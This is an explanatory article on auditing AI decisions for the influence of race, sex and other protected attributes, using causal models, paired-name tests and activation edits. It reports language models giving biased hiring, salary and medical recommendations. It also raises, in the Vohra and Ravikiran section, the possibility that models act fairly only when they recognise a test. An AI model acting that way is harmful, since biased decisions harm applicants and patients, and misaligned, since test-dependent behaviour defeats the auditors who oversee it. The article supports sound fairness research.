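# Testing whether protected attributes influence AI decisions without a causal justification

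## How a protected attribute can influence a decision

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age, religion or nationality, that decisions about people should not be based on. Banks, insurers, employers and police forces now use AI systems to make or advise on such decisions, and a protected attribute can influence the result in several ways. The system may read the attribute directly from a person's file. It may also use information that the attribute has affected, such as the subject a person studied, or information that is only correlated with it. Computer scientists and statisticians have developed tests that look for this influence and try to trace its route. Most of them draw on causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would happen if someone changed one thing and let the consequences follow. The tests do not settle whether a given route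 is acceptable, and expecting them to causes a good deal of confusion.

### The Berkeley admissions data

The field's favourite example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which did not involve AI. The university decided on 12,763 applications for the fall of 1973. As Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell reported in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), it admitted about 44 percent of the 8,442 men and about 35 percent of the 4,321 women. If men and women had been equally likely to be admitted, about 277 more women would have been admitted, and chance almost never produces a shortfall that large. The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) treats as a legend the common textbook claim that these figures led to a lawsuit against the university.

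Later writers often put the gap at 14 percentage points, when the university-wide figures give about 10. The larger number comes from a smaller dataset, which covers only the six largest departments and comes with the statistics software R. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* lists 1,198 admissions among 2,691 men (44.5 percent) and 557 among 1,835 women (30.4 percent). Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, break the same applicants down by department:

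| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, and the other two favoured men by only three or four percentage points. But men and women tended to apply to different departments. More than half of the men applied to A or B, which admitted over 60 percent of their applicants, compared with only about 7 percent of the women. Freedman and colleagues calculated what the overall admission rates would have been if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions, and got 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's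 paradox.

Of the 85 departments that Bickel and colleagues could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six admitted significantly fewer men. After accounting for department, they found that the campus had admitted about 60 more women than expected. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2 percent of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that many women applied to tended to be harder to get into.

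### A small model and the causal vocabulary

The explanation just given is causal, so it can be drawn as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables may directly affect which others. The usual graph for Berkeley has an arrow from sex to department, one from department to admission, and one straight from sex to admission. Department is a mediator, meaning that sex affects it and it affects the decision. An arrow means only that a direct effect is possible, so leaving one out is the stronger claim because it rules that effect out.

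A structural causal model gives each variable an equation and includes a probability distribution over unobserved background factors. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives one for Berkeley that combines all the departments into two groups. In the equations below, Bernoulli(p) is a random variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

- X ~ Bernoulli(0.5). X is the applicant's sex, 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and half of the applicants are men.
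- D ~ Bernoulli(0.5 + 0.2X). D is 1 for the sciences and 0 for arts and humanities. A woman applies to the sciences with probability 0.5. The 0.2 is the extra probability for a man, who therefore applies there with probability 0.7.
- Y ~ Bernoulli(0.1 + 0·X + 0.7D). Y is 1 for admission. Arts and humanities admit 10 percent of applicants. The 0.7 is what applying to the sciences adds, which brings the rate there to 80 percent. The 0 is the weight that the admissions committee gives to sex.

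In this model, 59 percent of men are admitted (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1), compared with 45 percent of women (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1). The 14-point gap comes entirely from the choice of department. The model is best treated as a teaching device, since it matches the real gap but little else. The real rates were 44.5 and 30.4 percent.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a chosen value x from outside and lets the effects follow. Under do(D = 1), for example, everybody applies to the sciences, and 80 percent of the men and 80 percent of the women get in. This is generally different from looking at the people who chose the sciences, because they may differ from the others in ways that also matter to the committee.

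A counterfactual describes what would have happened to a single person if one variable had been different. To compute counterfactuals, Plečko and Bareinboim replace the coins with two fixed background factors, one for the applicant's inclination towards science and one for the impression she leaves at interview. Each factor is a number between 0 and 1, and the result is 1 if the number is below the threshold in the equation. A woman whose numbers are 0.6 and 0.5 applies to arts and humanities, because 0.6 is above the women's threshold of 0.5 for choosing the sciences. The committee rejects her because 0.5 is above the arts and humanities threshold of 0.1. If she had been a man with the same numbers, she would have applied to the sciences, because 0.6 is below the men's threshold of 0.7, and been admitted, because 0.5 is below the sciences' threshold of 0.8. Her sex therefore changed the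 outcome, even though the committee never looked at it.

A confounder is a variable that influences the decision and is associated with the protected attribute without being an effect of it. The small model has none, but Plečko and Bareinboim's diagram of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether people will reoffend, includes age as a confounder. A person's race does not cause their age, but racial groups can differ in age, and age may affect the score.

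### How far the department figures go

The 14-point gap alone is also consistent with direct discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim compare their model with one that keeps the same equations for sex and department but models admission as Y ~ Bernoulli(0.1 + 0.14X + 0·D). In this second model, department has no effect on admission and being male directly raises the probability of admission by 14 percentage points, which produces the same overall gap.

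Admission figures for each department would distinguish these two models. If the committee ignores sex, men and women should be admitted at equal rates within each department. Under the other model, the rate for men should be 14 points higher in every department. Berkeley's figures look much closer to equal rates, which is essentially Bickel's argument. The argument assumes, as Bickel and colleagues stated openly, that the men and women who apply within a discipline are equally well qualified. They thought it was possible in theory to test this with examination scores and college grades, but that the practical difficulties were enormous.

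According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025), the statistician William Kruskal objected that comparing men and women within departments can mislead if a hidden factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Kruskal's example was the applicant's state of residence, and Bhadane and colleagues add technical skill. To use invented numbers, suppose that half of the men who apply to an engineering department are strong candidates, while all of the women who apply are strong. The department admits 60 percent of the strong men and 20 percent of the weak ones, so 40 percent of men overall. It also admits 40 percent of the women. The overall rates are equal, even though each woman had a lower chance of admission than an equally strong man.

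When Bhadane and colleagues allowed for a hidden factor of this kind at Berkeley, they found that the data from the six largest departments were compatible with committees ignoring sex but did not establish that they had. They call fairness in this case "undecidable" from the available data. That conclusion is weaker than Bickel's, but it seems right because the records contain nothing about how good the applicants were.

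### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

One way to stop a system from using race or sex is to remove it from the inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. This would not change the gap in the small Berkeley model, because the committee already gives sex a weight of zero.

Machine learning makes the problem worse because a system learns to use whatever helps it predict, including proxies. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it, so a system can respond to the attribute without ever seeing it. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) notes that an address often predicts a person's race fairly accurately and that choice of vocabulary may reveal gender. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) mentions names, visual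 features and the languages a family speaks at home.

Deleting the protected attribute can even create unfairness that was not there before. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example. An insurer is predicting how many accidents a driver will have. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. The insurer knows the color of a driver's car but not how aggressive the driver is. Members of one racial group also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents.

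In a made-up example, race and aggression are each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. A driver's taste for red cars equals race plus aggression, and the number of accidents equals aggression. An insurer that knows only a driver's taste for red cars predicts accidents best by halving it. A calm driver from group 1 then has a taste of 1 and pays for half an accident, while a calm driver from group 0 pays for none, although neither will have an accident. On average, group 1 pays for 0.75 accidents per driver and group 0 for 0.25, although both groups cause 0.5.

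If the insurer also knows each driver's race, it can subtract race from taste for red to get exactly aggression, so everyone pays for their own driving and the difference between the groups disappears. Kusner and colleagues show that, when the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on race and car colour makes this correction automatically. However, the fair price then depends explicitly on race, with a weight of minus one, so an auditor who changed the race on the form but not the car would see the price change.

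Adding the attribute back doesn't always solve the problem either. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a city uses arrest records to predict crime by neighbourhood. Because of segregated housing, racial groups live in different places, and the places with more police have more recorded arrests, whether or not their residents break the law more often. Neighbourhood does help predict who has an arrest record, so a model that fits the records well will reproduce the pattern of policing whether or not race is among its inputs. The insurer's problem was a misleading input, whereas the city's is that it has measured arrests but wants to know about crime.

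### Rates, influence and justification

Many audits skip causal models and compare rates between groups, and two criteria come up constantly.

- Demographic parity requires that every group receive the favourable decision at the same rate.
- Equalized odds requires that, among people whose true outcome is the same (all those who would in fact repay a loan, say), every group receive each prediction at the same rate.

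Demographic parity and equalized odds both compare rates, regardless of what produced them. The two small Berkeley models each miss demographic parity by 14 percentage points, even though the committee ignores sex in one and considers only sex in the other. Kilbertus and colleagues call such criteria observational and prove that, in general, they cannot determine whether an attribute influences a decision through a path that nobody has accepted as justified. Equalized odds cannot even be computed for Berkeley, because the admissions records do not show how the rejected applicants would have done as students.

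Examining admissions by department is better than comparing raw rates, but a total across departments can still hide opposite biases that cancel out. Bickel and colleagues imagine a university with two departments, machismatics and social warfare. Machismatics admits 50 fewer women than an unbiased department would. Social warfare admits no men and 50 more women than an unbiased department would, so the campus-wide measure of bias is zero.

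The same article defined discrimination as a decision influenced by the applicant's sex when sex is immaterial to the qualifications for entry. Later work splits this definition into two questions. The first is whether the attribute influences the output and, if so, along which routes. In the small Berkeley model it does, because changing an applicant's sex can change the department they apply to and therefore the decision. The second is whether that influence is justified, which the equations provide no information about.

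Kilbertus and colleagues make the division explicit by defining a resolving variable as one that the protected attribute influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". Their example is department choice, and a reader who accepts it as a resolving variable will find no fault with the committees in the small model. Loftus and colleagues are less ready to accept it. They write that applicants have some say in where they apply but no control over the gender norms they grew up with or the shortage of role models in a profession, so the outcome may be unfair even if every committee was even-handed. Bickel and colleagues had themselves concluded that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" into crowded and poorly funded fields. They noted that the departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, for which schools had not prepared girls and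 boys equally. People can agree on every number in the model and still disagree about whether a university must answer for that history or need only treat the applications in front of it alike.

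## Changing the attribute and comparing the outputs

The most direct way to test whether a system responds to a protected attribute is to give it two inputs that differ only in a marker of that attribute, often the applicant's name, and compare the decisions. This is called a paired-input test. Because the auditor writes the same résumé for both applicants, the test doesn't need the assumption that Bickel and colleagues had to make in their Berkeley study, that the men and women applying to a department were equally qualified.

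### From job advertisements to software

Economists developed the method to study human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They picked first names that were much more common in one racial group than the other in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive them as Black names. They answered most advertisements with two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly chose which résumé in each pair got the Black-sounding name. Applicants with White-sounding names got one callback for about every 10 résumés, and those with Black-sounding names got one for about every 15.

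The experiment showed this more clearly than survey data could have, because employers saw only what the researchers had written. In survey data, two workers who look alike to researchers may look different to the employer, who sees more of each applicant.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) scaled the design up to about 83,000 applications. Later papers give different figures for their result. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names after adjusting for employer and occupation, while *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.1 points.

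*Fairness Testing* (2017) applied the idea to computer programs. It introduced a causality-based measure of discrimination and a tool called Themis, which generates test inputs and computes the measure. It found discrimination to be common even in software designed to be fair. The comparison is also more exact with software, because an auditor can give a program the same file twice and change only the name. An employer who received one résumé under two names would probably notice, so economists send different résumés and compare averages.

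### The procedure and its arithmetic

A paired-input test has five steps:

1. Choose a marker of the attribute, such as a list of names that people reliably associate with one group.
2. Write pairs of inputs that are identical except for the marker.
3. Give each input to the system and record the decision.
4. Count the discordant pairs, meaning those whose two members receive different decisions, separately for each direction.
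5. Work out whether chance could plausibly produce the imbalance between the two directions.

Gao and colleagues applied this procedure to fourteen large language models. They took 6,006 real US job postings for entry-level work and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names. The researchers gave each model one applicant at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer with only "yes" or "no" whether the applicant should go on to a phone interview.

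GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. Pairs with the same answer affect both acceptance rates equally, so the rate for White-sounding names was higher by (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

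GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 percent of all applicants, so the difference is clearer in the rejection rates. It rejected roughly 10 percent of the applicants with Black-sounding names and 8 percent of those with White-sounding names.

McNemar's test asks whether the imbalance could be luck. If the name favoured neither group, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the 1,396 discordant pairs would split into about 698 each way. Write *b* for the 953 and *c* for the 443. The test statistic is

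χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6.

The 1 is a small correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time and would almost never reach 185.6.

The test treats every pair as separate evidence. But each posting supplied four pairs, and something about a posting might push all four the same way, so that they carry less information than four unrelated pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore drew 6,006 postings at random from their sample, allowing repeats and keeping each posting's pairs together, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Treating all the pairs as independent gives almost the same interval, so dependence between pairs from the same posting hardly mattered here. Dependence can matter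 much more when an audit reuses a handful of résumés thousands of times.

Testing fourteen models makes a false alarm more likely than testing one. If no model favoured either group, each test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 51 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so a model's result counts as significant only if chance would produce a result that extreme less than about 0.36 percent of the time.

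### Fourteen models, one of them from 2023

The table shows the results for race. A positive gap favours White-sounding names.

| Model | Accepted only the White-sounding name | Accepted only the Black-sounding name | Gap (points) | Survives correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | No |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | Yes |
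| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | No |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | No |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | Yes |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | No |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | No |
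| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | Yes |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | Yes |

After correction, seven of the thirteen later models favoured Black-sounding names, and none favoured White-sounding names. The results for sex, which cover thirteen models, look similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while nine of the others favoured women after correction. The largest margin in favour of women was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

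Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. There is good evidence that most later models don't favour White-sounding names in this task, but the evidence about the earlier generation comes from only one model. All fourteen models also received the same prompt and had to answer in a single word, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 family, which an employer might well leave on. Prompt wording can matter a good deal. Keita and colleagues cite a study by An and colleagues in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 prompt templates. Realistic context can also reveal gaps that a bare prompt does not.

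The suggested cause is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, pushed the models away from the patterns in the text they first learned from. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined this more directly by comparing ten open models before and after that training. Each model chose between two applicants for a job in one of 76 occupations, with names and graduation dates signalling race, sex and age. The models tended to prefer Black, female and younger applicants. The later training raised callbacks for Black applicants on average, but the average change was close to zero without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, two models that had started with gaps of about 7 points against Black applicants.

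Age showed a more consistent pattern. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after the later training, and the average shift was 3.6 points. Bone and colleagues also measured the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would choose less than half the time. This share rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent with the later training, mostly because the models agreed more about qualifications. Among the later versions, it was 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones. Employers who buy different models may therefore reject the same people, which no audit of a single model would show.

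### Why the audits disagree

Wilson and Caliskan's study (2024) is often cited as evidence that AI screening favours White men. It tested three embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that a program can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. Keita and colleagues report that the models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1 percent of cases. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lists the study among those in which White-associated names often ranked above Black-associated ones. Embedding models do not decide whom to interview, so a chatbot that says yes to both applicants does not refute these results.

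*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports less alarming results from a more recent test of an embedding ranker, but the test did not examine race. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, ranked 100 invented candidates for five jobs and added markers of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the researchers' tolerances. Two measures of ranking gave borderline results, one of them for the neutral version with no marker added, which suggests that not every borderline result in such a test is due to the marker.

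The same model can favour different groups in different tasks. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini accepted women more often than men, by 1.85 points. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked the same model to estimate salaries. In the role of an ordinary recruiter, it gave the male versions an average of $899 more. They tested five models in two roles, recruiter and senior expert, and the male versions had the higher average salary in every case, by between 0.98 and 2.82 percent.

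Keita and colleagues varied not only the name but also titles, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions. In one example, the woman is an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the man is a "technical" professional and "technical lead". An employer might pay a technical lead more for reasons unrelated to sex. To separate these cues, the researchers gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns then raised the pay estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it made up roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap. The gap therefore reflects both the applicant's sex and the wording the researchers chose to go with it.

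### Order, ties and noise

The layout of a test can affect the result as much as the attribute does. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated one applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black-sounding names received ratings about 0.05 of a point higher, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction.

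Being listed first moved an applicant up by 0.11 places in the rankings, or 0.094 in standardised units, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The data are not enough to establish that position had the larger effect, but an auditor who always listed the White applicant first could easily mistake the effect of position for racial preference. Bone and colleagues avoided this by showing each pair of applicants ten times in each order.

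In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés with six answer formats, using names to signal race, ethnicity and Indian caste. They found little or no name bias, but when a model compared two résumés directly, their order significantly changed which one it chose.

Forcing a model to choose between equal candidates can also produce misleading results. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 résumés that differed only in a final section on activities and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When they forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first, and selected minority candidates at only 0.39 times the rate for the Anglo comparator. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94 percent of the time and the disparity disappeared.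 Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 figure spurious, and it is certainly misleading about a system that scores applicants one at a time. But an employer with one vacancy and two equal applicants has to break the tie, and a system that habitually broke it the same way would harm people, so a forced choice is a fair test of a system that will have to make one.

Vohra and Ravikiran let models rank applicants as tied, and the models tied every set of otherwise identical applications, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time, so they might treat people equally only when they recognise a test. To check this, the researchers mixed applicants of different quality so that no single request looked like a test. The models volunteered that explanation for only 2 percent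 of these requests, and still showed no detectable racial preference. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 places for Black-sounding names, but the lending and triage data were much less precise.

Small mistakes in constructing the test can also create a gap in scores. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black-sounding names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but that part of the experiment had paired the two groups of names with different applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference fell to about 0.01.

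Outputs can also differ because of noise. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-oss-120b had 2,803 discordant pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, yet almost no gap. Names may have swayed its decisions in both directions, or the model may give different answers to the same question. Gao and colleagues treat the outputs as deterministic because they used a setting that makes a model always pick its likeliest next word, but Vohra and Ravikiran point out that this setting does not guarantee identical answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a clinical experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which an AI agent changed its action in 8.7 percent of reruns with nothing altered.

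Random changes of this kind add about equally to the discordant pairs favoring each group, so they don't create a gap between groups. But they make the total number of discordant pairs a poor measure of discrimination unless the auditor also reruns identical inputs.

Nghiem and colleagues included those reruns when they had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés. They swapped names associated with eight combinations of race and sex, and ran every version twice. Swapping the name changed the wording slightly more than rerunning the same name did. The facts stayed largely stable, but the sentence judging how well the applicant suited the job varied more. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, these differences made the decisions less stable without consistently favouring any group. Comparing group averages would show no problem, even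 though an individual applicant might have lost an interview because of a name.

### When a different answer might be right

A name has no bearing on whether someone can do a job, so a consistent preference for one group's names is hard to defend. In medicine, the attribute can be relevant. A patient's sex can affect which diagnoses a doctor needs to rule out, and a patient with no home may not be safe to discharge, so the auditor also has to ask whether a changed recommendation has a clinical reason.

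Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds and the same clinical details. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models made more than 1.7 million recommendations. They recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They recommended mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for others.

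Higher average rates of mental illness in some of these groups don't justify that last difference, because the symptoms in each case were the same. The article also notes that neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences. The paired comparison showed that the label changed the recommendation, but judging that it shouldn't have required medical knowledge.

Young and Matthews found no such effect in pain care. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six emergency or post-operative cases and 50 cases written by clinicians, varying the patient's race and sex. Some versions stated these directly, and others conveyed them only through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction, and every difference in estimated pain was less than one point on a ten-point scale. The result for opioids is less certain,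 because an earlier part of the study could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than race or sex. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 percent of responses from one configuration and 93 percent from another. These results do not contradict Omar and colleagues, whose largest effects concerned other labels and decisions.

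### What the comparison identifies

In causal terms, the auditor intervenes on the marker and holds the rest of the input fixed. If the test is well built, the marker caused any difference between the groups, but this finding covers only the system, prompt and kind of answer tested. The auditor also has to think of the marker in advance. Automated searches for unstated influences are meant to overcome this limitation.

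Employers might read a name as a sign of something other than race, such as social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this in two ways. They used birth certificates to find the education of the mothers who had chosen each name, and found little relationship between education and callbacks. They also reasoned that if Black-sounding names suggested poverty, a good address should help those applicants more than others, but it did not. This is decent evidence about employers in two cities, but it doesn't show how a language model responds to names. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from class. There is also a dispute about whether changing a name amounts to changing a person's race.

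A name can also signal a background too weakly, which can make a system look more even-handed than it is. Keita and colleagues checked whether four models could identify the backgrounds they had tried to signal. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the White versions only 8 percent of the time, mostly because they answered that the background could not be determined.

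The test misses any influence already built into the rest of the input. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned addresses at random and found that a wealthier neighbourhood brought more callbacks. Outside an experiment, segregated housing links address to race, so an audit that changes the name but keeps the address misses any influence through the address. Activities and interests on a résumé can also reveal background. In Chen and Xiao's test, models used them to identify the intended group about 76 percent of the time, with no name and with the same language listed on every résumé. The test found almost no effect on the scores, with any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates below 0.13 points out of 100, but the information remains available to a system after an employer has removed the names.

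The small Berkeley model would pass a paired-input test despite its 14-point gap, because the committee ignores sex. The car insurer that ignores race would also pass, although it overcharges calm drivers in one group. The test would even fail the insurer that uses race to correct this overcharge.

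## Finding the attribute inside the model and in its stated reasons

A paired-input test needs only a system's inputs and outputs. An auditor who can also see inside the system can look for a proxy for the protected attribute among the intermediate steps and change those steps directly. If the system writes out its reasons, the auditor can check whether they mention what changed the decision.

### Proxies inside a program

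*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use for programs whose code the auditor can read. A program uses a proxy if one of its components, such as a question in a decision tree, is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the output.

Their main example is a bank that decides on loans. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The bank's customers live in four neighbourhoods of equal size. Everyone in W1 and W2 is White, everyone in B1 and B2 is Black, and half of each group is keen to borrow. The bank doesn't record race. Each decision tree below contains one question about where the customer lives.

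| Decision tree | White and Black customers offered loans | Question's association with race | Question's influence | Proxy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend only in W1 and W2 | 100% and 0% | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Lend only in W1 and B1 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Ask whether the customer lives in W1 or W2, then lend to keen customers whatever the answer | 50% and 50% | 1 | 0 | No |
| Lend to keen customers in W1 and W2, and to reluctant ones in B1 and B2 | 50% and 50% | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

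Influence is the chance that the decision changes when the answer to the question is swapped for that of a randomly chosen customer. For the association between a component X and an attribute Z, Datta and colleagues use

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z).

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty left about X once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent. It counts how well each predicts the other because a detailed input almost always predicts race to some extent. Here, a customer's race can be predicted with certainty from their exact neighbourhood, but their race only narrows the neighbourhood down to two, so the association is 0.5.

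The influence condition keeps an auditor from condemning the bank that asks a question and ignores the answer, and the association condition does the same for the bank that lends in W1 and B1, which treats the races alike. Under the last tree, both groups get loan offers equally often, but the Black customers who get offers are the ones who don't want them. Comparing approval rates would miss this, and a paired-input test could not change the customer's race because the form doesn't include it. This is why the auditor needs to read the code.

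Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on how outputs depend on inputs can satisfy all four of a set of reasonable requirements. One requirement is that replacing race with a perfect predictor of it still counts as using race. Their definition therefore depends on how the program is written, so two programs that always make the same decisions can get different verdicts, and someone could evade the test by rewriting the code.

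The researchers tested the method on a dataset of about 48,000 people, treating a prediction of high income as approval for a loan. They deleted sex from the inputs and trained a decision tree. The tree's first split was on relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". The repair program kept this split but replaced a later split on education with a constant, which reduced the first split's influence. The method relies on people to decide which proxies are acceptable.

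The search can miss weak proxies that matter only in combination. It also needs data on the protected attribute. Datta and colleagues did not design it for deep learning models, which may have billions of parameters and no readable questions.

### Finding a direction and removing it

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can treat the list as a point in space and look for a direction that separates, say, texts about men from texts about women. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for race and gender at every layer:

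1. Give the model texts that signal one group or the other, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its usual spread, so that naturally large numbers do not dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. While the model is making decisions, move every activation *v* to the midpoint along *u* and leave the rest of it alone: *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

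Suppose an activation has only two numbers and *u* is (1, 0). If the group averages along *u* are 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2, and the edit turns (3.4, 0.7) into (2, 0.7). Setting the first number to zero would also remove the difference, but neither group's values are normally near zero. In early trials, zeroing left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The researchers then repeat the paired-input test with the edit in place. If the gap between the groups shrinks, something carried by that direction was influencing the decisions.

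A model can represent race without using it, so finding the direction is not enough to show that race influences its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a racially associated name. The model approved 27.27 percent of the White-named applicants and 27.13 percent of the Black-named ones. But inside the model, the difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last one.

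They then added the difference to the activations of 32 approved applicants with White-associated names. At 40 times its normal size, in some of the middle layers, it turned almost all of the approvals into denials. Applying the difference in the opposite direction rarely turned denials into approvals for applicants with Black-associated names. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect, but they were also smaller to begin with, which weakens the comparison. The experiment shows that race could change the model's decisions when the difference was greatly amplified. At its normal size, the difference had left approval rates practically equal. Removing a direction is therefore better evidence about ordinary decisions than amplifying it.

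### Hiring with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks tested whether instructions against bias still work when a prompt resembles a real hiring task. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about fairness.

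With little other context, the instructions kept the racial gap below 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for brief reasoning first removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also required candidates to be in the top 10 percent. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.) The largest gaps were about 12 points.

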